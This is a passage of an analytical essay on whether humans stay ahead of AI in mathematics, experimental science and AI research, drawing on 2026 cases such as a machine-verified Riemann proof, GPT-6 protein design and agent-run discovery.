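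Mathematicians routinely rely on testimony, as the two philosophers acknowledge. Thurston learned as a student that he could cite a theorem without reading its proof, as long as people in the field were comfortable with it. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians use as a tool although they don't expect any one person to hold the whole proof in mind.

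The argument therefore depends on what a person could check "in principle". If that includes a proof too long for any one mathematician to hold in mind, it is hard to see why it excludes Alpöge's code, since a formal proof spells out every step. The code does have the important fault of not separating the few key ideas from the millions of routine steps around them. But long human proofs have the same fault to a smaller degree, so it doesn't clearly distinguish what is a proof from what isn't.

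Alessandro Masullo's attempt to prove the hypothesis without AI shows the risk of putting intelligibility first. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated his 940-page manuscript into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it assumes what it is meant to prove. People can read and discuss Masullo's argument, but it did not establish the theorem, while Alpöge's unreadable code did. De Toffoli and Duede can reply that a proof has to be both correct and intelligible. But for anyone who can have only one of the two and wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, the code is the better choice.

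### Explaining the Riemann proof

The third step of the argument, that nobody can understand the proof, describes the situation at a particular time. A few days after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told The Register: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, distinguish more formally between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why. Once the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative had certified the code, mathematicians could say publicly why they accepted the theorem. They still had to work out why the argument succeeds, which of its ideas matter, and where else those ideas might lead.

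That work started within days. McBurnett lists several results:

- Luke Sernau's much shorter version of the code came with a reading guide.
- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation that Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote under his direction, and then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof.
- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust.
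- Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument, with links to the lines of Lean code.

Liu's complete written proof takes nearly 700 pages, so a 45-page outline must leave out most of the argument. But an outline is closer to what Buzzard was asking for, because someone who wants to know why a theorem is true needs the main ideas first. In an example from Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's August proof to Terence Tao in half an hour on the telephone, even though AI had helped to find the proof.

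By the end of November, the Riemann proof was moving towards the kind of proof that De Toffoli and Duede want. If the product of mathematics is human understanding, AI is already helping to produce it. People chose what to explain and how, but AI did much of the drafting and shortening.

### Tao's five stages

Tao describes how an open problem becomes a settled part of mathematics. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, and adds to it whenever it could be met in a way that would leave mathematicians dissatisfied. Wrong solutions would meet the first goal, so he adds verification. Correct solutions that nobody understands would meet the revised goal, so he adds explanation. He ends up with five stages and takes a different view of AI at each.

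| Stage | What has to happen | Where AI stood in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Somebody finds a proof | Already much faster in many cases |
| Verification | Somebody establishes that it is correct | Already much faster in many cases |
| Exposition | Somebody explains it clearly | Mixed: clean prose that dwells on trivial steps and hurries past new ones, but likely to improve |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians digest it, value it and use it | Useful for filtering out bad papers, but no replacement for human referees |
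| Absorption | The result finds its best form and enters the textbooks | Least suited to AI, and the most valuable stage |

Tao does not argue that AI could never do the last two stages. He argues that authors and their tools cannot complete acceptance by themselves, because it consists of other people changing how they think and work. That is true however good AI becomes, but it is equally true of human authors. Andrew Wiles could not accept the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on behalf of other number theorists. Acceptance, like refereeing, does not show who found the proof.

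Absorption is different because it requires creative work. Somebody has to state the result in its natural generality, find what Tao calls its "right proof rather than its first proof", and connect it with neighbouring results. Whether AI can do this is again the question of whether it can build theories. The fast rewriting of the Riemann proof suggests that AI can help with the early part. Tao also points out that AI companies depend on this work, because it produced the textbooks their models learned from. If people stopped writing textbooks, models would have to write new ones or be trained without them.

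He proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result, with proper credit to earlier work, shouldn't publish it, and that people should treat the proof as "incomplete" even if a computer has verified it. The rule responds to a change that Hadari and Koberda describe. Until recently, a correct, well-explained paper was good evidence that its author understood the subject. Now an author can submit a sophisticated explanation that a model wrote, so the text no longer shows what the author understands, and a talk with questions from experts is a better test.

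"Incomplete" is also easier to defend than "not a proof". By Tao's rule the Riemann proof was incomplete on the day of its release, because Alpöge had not mastered large parts of it, but other people could complete it. Less famous results raise the same problem. Tao reports that websites such as the Erdős problems database hold dozens of AI-generated solutions, many of them probably correct, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. Some of the submitters say they are not qualified to judge.

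### Who can produce human understanding

Even if the product of mathematics is human understanding, which only people can have, it doesn't follow that only people can produce it. Students have to do their own learning, but their teacher may deserve most of the credit, and the argument gives no reason why the teacher must be human.

Thurston's half-serious definition of mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics" partly hides this gap. The first "human" excludes machines from the profession whatever they achieve, while the second states an aim, that people should understand mathematics. Thurston had no reason to separate the two in 1994, when only humans could do the work. If the definition did not require mathematicians to be human, AI could surpass them by his measure of success, because a machine could help people think about mathematics better than any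 professor does.

One version of the view does guarantee people a lasting role. If the value of mathematics lies in people working things out for themselves, a machine cannot do that for them. A car cannot run a marathon for a runner either, even though cars have been faster than runners for more than a century. People who value mathematics in this way have a good reason to keep doing it, but they have not shown that humans will keep making the important new results, which Tsimerman and others expect AI to take over.

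In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, the Fields medallist Gowers (2026) sees the attraction of this version but is wary of it. He writes that solving a problem after months or years of struggle is extremely satisfying, but he worries that defending mathematics on this ground means resisting an easier method because a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys the harder one. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Pro solved two problems that he liked and had thought hard about, each at the first attempt. He found the experience "not particularly pleasant", but he was quite pleased to see the problems solved.

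### If AI explains better than people do

Gowers then sets aside the main complaint about AI proofs by imagining a future in which AI has solved many problems, formal checking has removed any doubt about the solutions, and a language model can explain each one in as much or as little detail as the reader wants. He suggests that mathematicians might then choose the best of this material and write books about it, but immediately doubts this, because some future ChatGPT might ask a reader about their tastes and background and write the ideal textbook for that one person. Whenever somebody proposes a lasting role for humans, he asks why AI couldn't fill it. The human-understanding view doesn't answer this question, because it requires humans to understand mathematics but leaves open who can explain it.

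Tao argues that an explanation can be too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. An AI-polished proof can make hard and routine steps look equally easy. Tao learned a great deal by fighting through the difficult papers of the analyst Jean Bourgain, and he illustrates this with a page of a 1991 paper that he annotated in frustration when he was young. Moradifam adds that a fluent solution can give students the illusion that they understand it. But the same tools can also give a hint instead of an answer, or try another example, as a patient tutor would. Both problems come from how people use AI to explain, and better tools and habits could correct them.

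The way developers train models is a more serious difficulty. Gamburd points out that developers reward a model when a checker accepts its proof, whether or not a person could read it. He expects AI to produce proofs so long and strange that nobody could understand them in a lifetime. Developers could reward shorter proofs, or explanations that help readers pass a test afterwards, though testing readers would be slow and expensive.

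Some theorems may have no proof short enough for a person to follow. No human or machine teacher could help with those, because there would be no simpler proof to teach. The strictest form of the human-understanding view implies that certifying such a theorem would add nothing to mathematics, even if engineers could use the result. That seems too strong, since people can rely on a theorem whose proof they can't follow, as they rely on a measurement.

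### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A small experiment in chess tested whether people can learn ideas that a superhuman machine found for itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero never studied human games, and its knowledge is spread across the numbers inside a neural network. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract some of that knowledge and teach it to four top grandmasters.

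The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished positions where it applied some idea from positions where it didn't. They kept an idea only if teaching it to a weaker version of the program made that version play better in new positions of the same kind. They also discarded ideas that already appeared in human games.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the surviving ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's own choices and calculations, and tried new positions built on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

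The study had only four players, and all of them had the lesson, so there was no control group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone. The test also rewarded them for choosing AlphaZero's moves, so they may have learned its preferences without being able to say why its moves are good. Even so, the result is evidence that humans can learn some machine-made ideas. It also shows what human understanding would look like after machines had taken the lead. The grandmasters learned something real, but they learned it from AlphaZero, which remained far stronger.

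The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed an AlphaZero Test for mathematics. As Gamburd describes it, one would give a proving system no outside data or theory, state a conjecture of Ramanujan's as he stated it, and ask whether it is true. Sarnak predicts that the system would fail, because today's proof depends on theories that people built over decades, which also let mathematicians understand and communicate ideas. If he is right, a machine that proves deep results will have to use concepts, and people may be able to learn them. If he is wrong, people could know that very interesting statements are true without understanding why.

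### Whether a machine understands

Philosophers do not agree on what mathematical understanding is, so they cannot easily say whether a machine has it. Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026) collects several recent accounts. In one, understanding is having the abilities needed to reason successfully. In another, a reader must reconstruct the plan behind a proof to understand it. In a third, understanding is a relation between a person and a piece of mathematics that usually involves abstraction and visualisation but cannot be reduced to them.

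On the first account, current models can reasonably be said to have some understanding. They have explained the Riemann proof and helped people shorten and extend it, and someone who did all that would normally count as understanding it. People directed the work, so it doesn't show how well a model would have done alone. If understanding requires a conscious experience of seeing why something is true, nobody knows how to test whether a language model has it.

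Whether machines understand mathematics matters less to this debate than it seems to. If they don't, they can still find proofs and write explanations that people learn from, just as people learn from textbooks. If they do, they could, without people, achieve much of what Thurston valued. Supporters of his view would then have to explain why only human understanding counts. They could answer that they care about people, which is a good reason to prefer one future to another but isn't evidence that AI will fall short of humans in mathematics.

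### Litt's library and Gowers's fear

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, accepts that AI might surpass humans at proving every kind of theorem, but he still expects mathematicians to enjoy what comes after. In a February 2026 essay he imagined a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain the answer to any question. He thinks mathematicians "would be unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". They would ask how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then their own favourite conjectures, and keep working until they understood the answers. He told Scientific American, "My job wouldn't even change at all" (Howlett, 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

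Litt's own job might not change much if he already spends his days trying to understand things. But nobody in the library can create a new proof, and the guides are already excellent at explaining, so he has conceded both the production of theorems and much of the teaching. Mathematicians would still choose questions and learn, which fits Thurston's ideal, but the library would be the leading producer of theorems.

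Gowers imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears that AI could have a similar effect without killing anyone, because people would no longer want to spend years acquiring expertise when a machine already has the answers. After a decade or two there might be a vastly larger literature and no community of experts who understand it.

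In both stories machines have the answers, but the stories differ over whether people would still put in the effort. What happened in Thurston's field of foliations supports Gowers, since people left when they thought somebody else would solve everything. The response to OpenAI's October release supports Litt. Hadari and Koberda report that mathematicians organised seminars on the results and wrote their own explanations almost by instinct. But that happened within weeks, and most of the people involved were presumably mathematicians already. Gowers's worry is about students who have not yet decided whether to begin, and it will take years to find out what they do.

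Gowers suggests a change of incentives that might help. If one person gets an AI to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another digests the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it, he would give the second person most of the credit. That would answer one of Thurston's complaints, that mathematicians reward theorems and neglect the people who spread understanding. People could also still earn credit after AI was proving most of the theorems. The mathematician David Bessis supports such a change from his own experience. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he writes that solving a classical problem permanently raised his standing, although he thinks his better work was in the definitions he had written.

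### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

The most prominent collective response is the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. A group of mathematicians and other researchers published it in June 2026, after a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,000 people had signed it by late July. Harris (2026), a co-author of the declaration, says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

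The declaration lists values that its signatories want to preserve, including proofs that show why a conclusion is true, authors who take responsibility for their results, and arguments that anyone can follow without proprietary equipment. It makes 23 recommendations. Tao and Gowers quote several of them, which ask mathematicians and their organisations to:

- disclose their use of AI and other software, and take responsibility for what they publish;
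- provide precise references, and formal proofs where feasible, so that reviewers have less to do;
- find and credit the earlier work on which an AI-assisted result depends;
- keep credit and responsibility with people, and not assign them to automated systems;
- oppose the use of mathematical writing as training data without consent;
- insist on publication in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books.

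Gowers attended the workshop but did not sign. He agrees with most of the recommendations for individual mathematicians but doubts the one about human authorship. He thinks nobody should credit a person with an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, although people explained it very well and it used a good deal of human mathematics. He has little attachment to the present system of journals and thinks a ban on training would have little effect because nearly all new papers are free to read online.

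The recommendation to keep credit with people concerns who should answer for a result. Mathematicians could adopt it even if AI made every discovery, so it can't settle who found the result. Hadari and Koberda defend human mathematics by arguing that each generation should pass on the ability to take part in mathematics and understand it, whether or not mathematical progress still needs people.

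## Does experimental science keep humans ahead?

A program can check a formal proof in minutes, but testing a claim about nature, such as whether a drug shrinks tumours or a protein binds to its target, requires an experiment, which takes time and money and may give a misleading answer. Humans might therefore keep the lead in biology or chemistry long after losing it in number theory.

### Why no program can certify a fact about nature

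A proof that Lean accepts stays valid, but an experiment can succeed by luck or because of a contaminated sample. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. Its test detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. The laboratory will get positive results for 40 of the true hypotheses and about 48 of the 950 false ones, so fewer than half of its positive results will be right. Repeating the 88 positive tests independently would leave about 32 true results and two or three false ones, but it takes another round of experiments.

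The problem gets worse when hypotheses are easy to generate. If a model generated 9,000 more, only 50 of them true, and the laboratory tested them all, it would double its number of true findings, but only about 14% of its positive results would be right.

Noise also weakens the training loop that has worked so well in mathematics. Lean can check 64 attempted proofs correctly almost at once, whereas a laboratory might need weeks to test 64 proposed molecules and would misjudge some of them. Simulations are a poor substitute for laboratory tests. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI's account of building a protein model with a biotechnology firm, warns that tests run only on a computer are "often of limited value" because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

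Experimenters have one advantage over people who work in business, politics or war. King, who built some of the first robot scientists, points out that nature doesn't deliberately mislead them, though their observations may be noisy.

### The case for a lasting bottleneck

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and getting people to adopt those products. Each happens at its own pace, and they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do where mistakes are dangerous. In medicine, for example, a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, whether a person or an AI thought of the drug.

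Their essay *Could AI slow science?* describes a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers has grown exponentially without matching growth in progress. If AI mainly makes papers easier to write, it could widen this gap and fill the literature with errors. Their own review found mistakes in the use of machine learning affecting more than 600 papers. In a 2026 *Nature* study of about 41 million papers, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but together covered a slightly narrower range of topics. Some of the difference in output may be because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

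Experimenters also know things they have never written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that nobody succeeded from published descriptions alone, and that those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Language models learn mostly from text, so their training would leave out this knowledge.

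A randomised trial run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025 is consistent with this. The group gave 153 novices a series of standard biology laboratory tasks. About 5% of those who could use language models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models are now more than a year out of date. The trial also tested how well models coach beginners, not how well they choose experiments for skilled technicians to run.

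The need for tacit skill limits AI in practice, but not in principle. People acquire this skill by practice, and a robot with cameras and sensors could practise too. The skill is also mostly manual, and many laboratory heads who have not used a pipette in years are still considered scientists.

### How much faster a project can go

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days. The scientists spend 70 of them reading, thinking and analysing data, and 30 running experiments. If AI does the first part a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.7 days and the project takes 30.7, which is a speedup of about 3.3. A model that thought infinitely fast would hardly help further, because the project would still take 30 days. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

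1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speedup. For the work in the example to speed up that much, the experiments would also have to go about three times faster, taking 9.3 days instead of 30.

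Experimental science could move faster. A team with enough equipment can run experiments side by side, and it needs fewer of them if it chooses them better. Sometimes a calculation can replace the experiment. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory often took months or years, and King notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has now supplied predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that people had measured over decades, and no such collection exists for most questions in biology.

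*Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* uses AlphaFold to illustrate the remaining limit, since faster design does little for a drug that then waits years for clinical trials. However, the paper's model multiplies together the productivity of four stages of research. Taken literally, this model has no such limit, because making one stage a hundred times more productive would make the whole process a hundred times more productive. The limit appears when one adds up the time each stage takes, as in the drug example.

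The experimental bottleneck limits humans as well as AI. Given the same laboratory, a human team would finish the project in 100 days and an AI in 31. The 30 days of experiments shrink the AI's lead from a hundredfold to about threefold, but they do not put the human team ahead. Slow experiments also make it more important to choose them well. If each attempt takes a month, a researcher whose ideas work one time in three will succeed in three months on average, while one whose ideas work one time in ten will need ten. To stay ahead, people would have to be better at choosing, performing or interpreting experiments.

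### Proteins designed by a general-purpose model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs are proteins that bind to a target in the body. Specialised AI models have been designing new binding proteins for several years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, released on 24 November 2026, tests whether a general-purpose model can design them by reasoning and writing code.

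In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to bind them. Specialised models then chose the amino acids and selected the most promising candidates. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. According to oaoage's Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 bound a single target, IL-17A, while only one bound TrkA. If about 64 designs were tested per target, the success rate would have been about 28% for IL-17A and less than 2% for TrkA.

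The Chinese report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026) compares GPT-6.2's overall success rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model. The comparison is rough because the two sets of targets overlap only partly. At these rates, a laboratory would need to test about nine of GPT-6.2's designs to find one that works, but only about five of RFdiffusion's.

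GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from proteins that already worked. It rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. It also redesigned pieces of five antibodies that doctors use as drugs, and 179 of the 272 new versions still bound. On MotifBench, a computer-only test of designing a protein around a fixed fragment, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's best internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. OpenAI itself had warned about this kind of score, and nobody has yet tested those designs in a laboratory.

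Binding is also only an early step towards a drug. According to oaoage, OpenAI acknowledges that tests of stability, biological activity and safety would come later. It also acknowledges that its models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

Almost nobody designs a new binding protein from scratch without software, so software had already surpassed unaided humans at this task before GPT-6. The GPT-6 result is new because a general-purpose model now does part of a job that used to require a purpose-built one.

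### The repeats beside a viral enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in the DNA of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one instruction, to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 candidate families of partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

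An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, it noticed a repeating pattern, counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists then found that the virus copies the repeats into a set of distinct short RNA molecules. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

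Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists objected that it was hardly a discovery yet. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and the real work is finding out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports this. Researchers described its repeats in 1987, showed that they belong to an immune system in 2007 and turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012. An AI agent that noticed the repeats in an afternoon would have shortened those 25 years very little.

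Others doubted that the discovery was new. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his unpublished doctoral work describes the same pattern. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. Mestre had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and its biology team cannot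 read them.

If Anthropic is right, Claude found in a day something that specialists had thought worth years of study, and coming second hardly diminishes that. But if Mestre's work reached the model, the result is little evidence of what agents can do alone. The dispute closely resembles the one over Navier–Stokes, and outsiders can't settle it while Mestre's work remains unpublished. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted in Recul's report, thinks agents like these do "grunt work" very well if experts direct them, and he points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

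### From a hypothesis to a tested result

Other systems have carried out more of the cycle of proposing an idea, testing it and learning from the result. Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse introduced in 2025, started from the name of a disease, dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature, suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data and proposed a second round. That round identified ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma, though nobody has shown that the drug helps patients with dry macular degeneration.

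Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents generate hypotheses and then debate and rank them, reached an unpublished result in biology the same year. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of viral DNA spread between species of bacteria. They gave the system the question before publishing their answer, and within two days it ranked that answer first. New Scientist pointed out that a 2023 paper by the team, which the system had read, already contained an important part of the answer. Co-Scientist still made the last step, but that step was smaller than the first reports suggested.

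Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (December 2025) reported a test in which OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve molecular cloning, a routine method for copying a piece of DNA by putting it into bacteria. The model proposed changes to the recipe, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. The final recipe was 79 times as efficient as the starting one. Cloning suits this approach unusually well because each test is quick and the result is a number.

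Interpreting results seems to be harder for AI than finding them. Outside scientists checked reports by Kosmos, a system from the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific that reads papers and analyses data for hours at a time. They judged 79% of its statements accurate, but only about 58% of those that combined evidence into a broader conclusion. At that accuracy, a scientist would want to check a conclusion before acting on it. The system dates from late 2025, and newer models may do better.

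### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots were doing experiments without human hands before language models existed. King's team built Adam, a robot that studied yeast. To test competing hypotheses about which genes make which enzymes, it chose and ran experiments that would distinguish between them, then revised the probability of each. In 2009 the team reported that Adam had identified the functions of several genes, and they confirmed its conclusions by hand. Its successor, Eve, screened chemicals as possible drugs. King traces modern "self-driving laboratories" to Eve. In these laboratories, software picks each set of experiments based on the previous results.

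Language models make such laboratories easier to direct. Coscientist, a 2023 system unrelated to Google's, searched the internet for information, wrote the code for a robot and carried out well-known chemical reactions. People moved the plates of samples between machines but made none of the decisions. In February 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell by 40%. Staff prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. No human team would have tried so many mixtures by hand, and in this case AI speeded up the experiments too.

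But a robotic laboratory can also misidentify what it has made. In 2023 a laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, using AI to choose recipes and to identify the products from X-ray patterns. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. In most cases, they argued, the software had mistaken a known, disordered compound for the new, ordered target. Human chemists caught the error, which is evidence that people were better at interpreting such patterns in 2023.

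Human experiments are not a very reliable standard for judging machines. In 2022 King and colleagues used the robot Eve to retest 74 claims from published papers on breast cancer cells, and found good evidence that 22 could be reproduced by different teams or under different conditions. A robot that records every step could make such checks routine, which would help because scientists have little incentive to replicate published work.

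### Physics without an experiment

In theoretical physics the immediate test is a calculation, so the work looks more like mathematics. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* describes a February 2026 result by physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study, Vanderbilt, Cambridge and Harvard. They were studying amplitudes, which are used to calculate how likely gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, are to scatter in a given way. The physicists had worked out the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand, and the expressions were long. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified them, spotted the pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the physicists checked it.

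The formula follows from a theory that physicists already accept, and it applies to arrangements of gluons that cannot occur in an ordinary collision, so nobody had to wait for an experiment. A new theory of nature would have to be tested. Even if a model passed the 1911 test by deriving general relativity, astronomers would still have had to photograph an eclipse to check the theory, as they did for Einstein in 1919.

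### Who asked, who tested and who read the result

| Case | Who chose the question | Who ran the experiment | Who read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2's binding proteins | OpenAI chose the targets | Onava | People at the two companies |
| Claude's viral repeats | People wrote the brief; agents chose which lead to follow | Anthropic's scientists | Agents read the DNA; scientists read the laboratory tests |
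| Robin | People named the disease; Robin chose the approach | Human scientists | Robin analysed the data |
| Co-Scientist | Penadés's team | Penadés's team, beforehand | Penadés's team |
| GPT-5 and cloning | OpenAI and Red Queen Bio | Red Queen Bio's scientists | GPT-5, between rounds |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | The two companies | Robots, with staff loading them | GPT-5, between rounds |
| Adam | King's team chose yeast genes; Adam chose the hypotheses | Adam | Adam, then people by hand |
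| A-Lab | People, from a list of predicted materials | Robots | Software, then human critics |
| Gluon amplitudes | Physicists | Nobody | Physicists checked the formula |

People chose the general subject in every case. King thinks humans are still better at recognising which questions are important and not merely tractable, but these cases are weak evidence for that because nobody gave the machines a free choice. The brief for the viral DNA search came closest to giving them one, and the agents picked out something interesting enough that two groups wanted credit for it.

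People also did most of the physical work. Whether the AI was working alone depends on what they contributed. A technician who follows a professor's instructions doesn't usually share the credit for the idea, and by the same standard an AI could direct people's lab work and still get credit for the idea. But scientists who choose which of 19 reports to pursue, or who notice that an X-ray pattern is wrong, contribute judgement.

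None of the nine cases includes a fair comparison between an AI and a human team. Such a comparison would give both the same laboratory, budget and broad question, and ask outside scientists to judge the results a year later without knowing which were the AI's.

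## AI research done by AI, and work that cannot be tested

AI research is an experimental science too, but its experiments run on computers. To test an idea for training models better, a researcher writes the code, trains a small model and measures the result, and an AI agent can do all of this without a technician. Unlike machines that surpassed people in chemistry or biology, machines that surpassed people in AI research would produce better AI researchers, which could then produce better AI.

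### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. His argument has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

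Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Klainerman notes Good's condition that people must be able to keep the machine under control.

The argument's premise is stronger than necessary, because a machine that was better than people only at AI research could start the loop, even if it was poor at law or poetry. But the loop would not necessarily speed up. Suppose that every doubling in the quality of AI researchers makes research s times faster, while the next doubling takes h times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes h/s times as long as the one before. Let the first take 12 months and let s be 2. If h is 1.5, the next doublings take 9 months, then 6.75, and so on, and the total never passes 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months, however many there are. Physical limits would end the process well before that. If h is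 3, the next doublings take 18 months and then 27, so progress slows down even though machines do all the research.

Nobody knows what h and s would be. The value of s depends partly on how long experiments run, since training a large model can take months and faster thinking doesn't shorten that time.

### Improving the parts

Klainerman doubts that anything built so far resembles Good's loop. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, but it used a learning method that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, goes further by rewriting its own coding software and testing each change on programming problems. Some changes make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, proposes improvements to algorithms, including algorithms used to train the language model it runs on.

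He accepts that these systems improve parts of their own machinery and can do so without a person approving each change, but people chose the goals and the tests. He compares these parts to those of a living cell, and sees no evidence that improved parts of an AI system would add up to a process that sustains itself.

This is a good objection to the idea that AI would go on improving without people. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that AI will accelerate AI research. If each model makes the next one quicker to build, progress speeds up even while people set every goal. By Amdahl's law, the work that people still do limits the speedup, so agents that did half the work instantly would only double the pace.

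Klainerman also expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the major improvements that need new ideas. AI companies have begun to publish evidence relevant to this forecast.

### What OpenAI counted

The most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's researchers use agents in their work. OpenAI groups the tasks they give to agents by how long a person would need, and estimates how often the agent succeeds without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

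AI agents' success varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex inference coding, which means writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers presumably kept the work they thought agents would do badly. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, which can raise the average even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks throughout the year. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, and inference coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from about 36% to about 57%. OpenAI's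 agents probably did improve, since newer models do better on many independent tests, but the study can't separate that improvement from the effect of researchers learning what to delegate.

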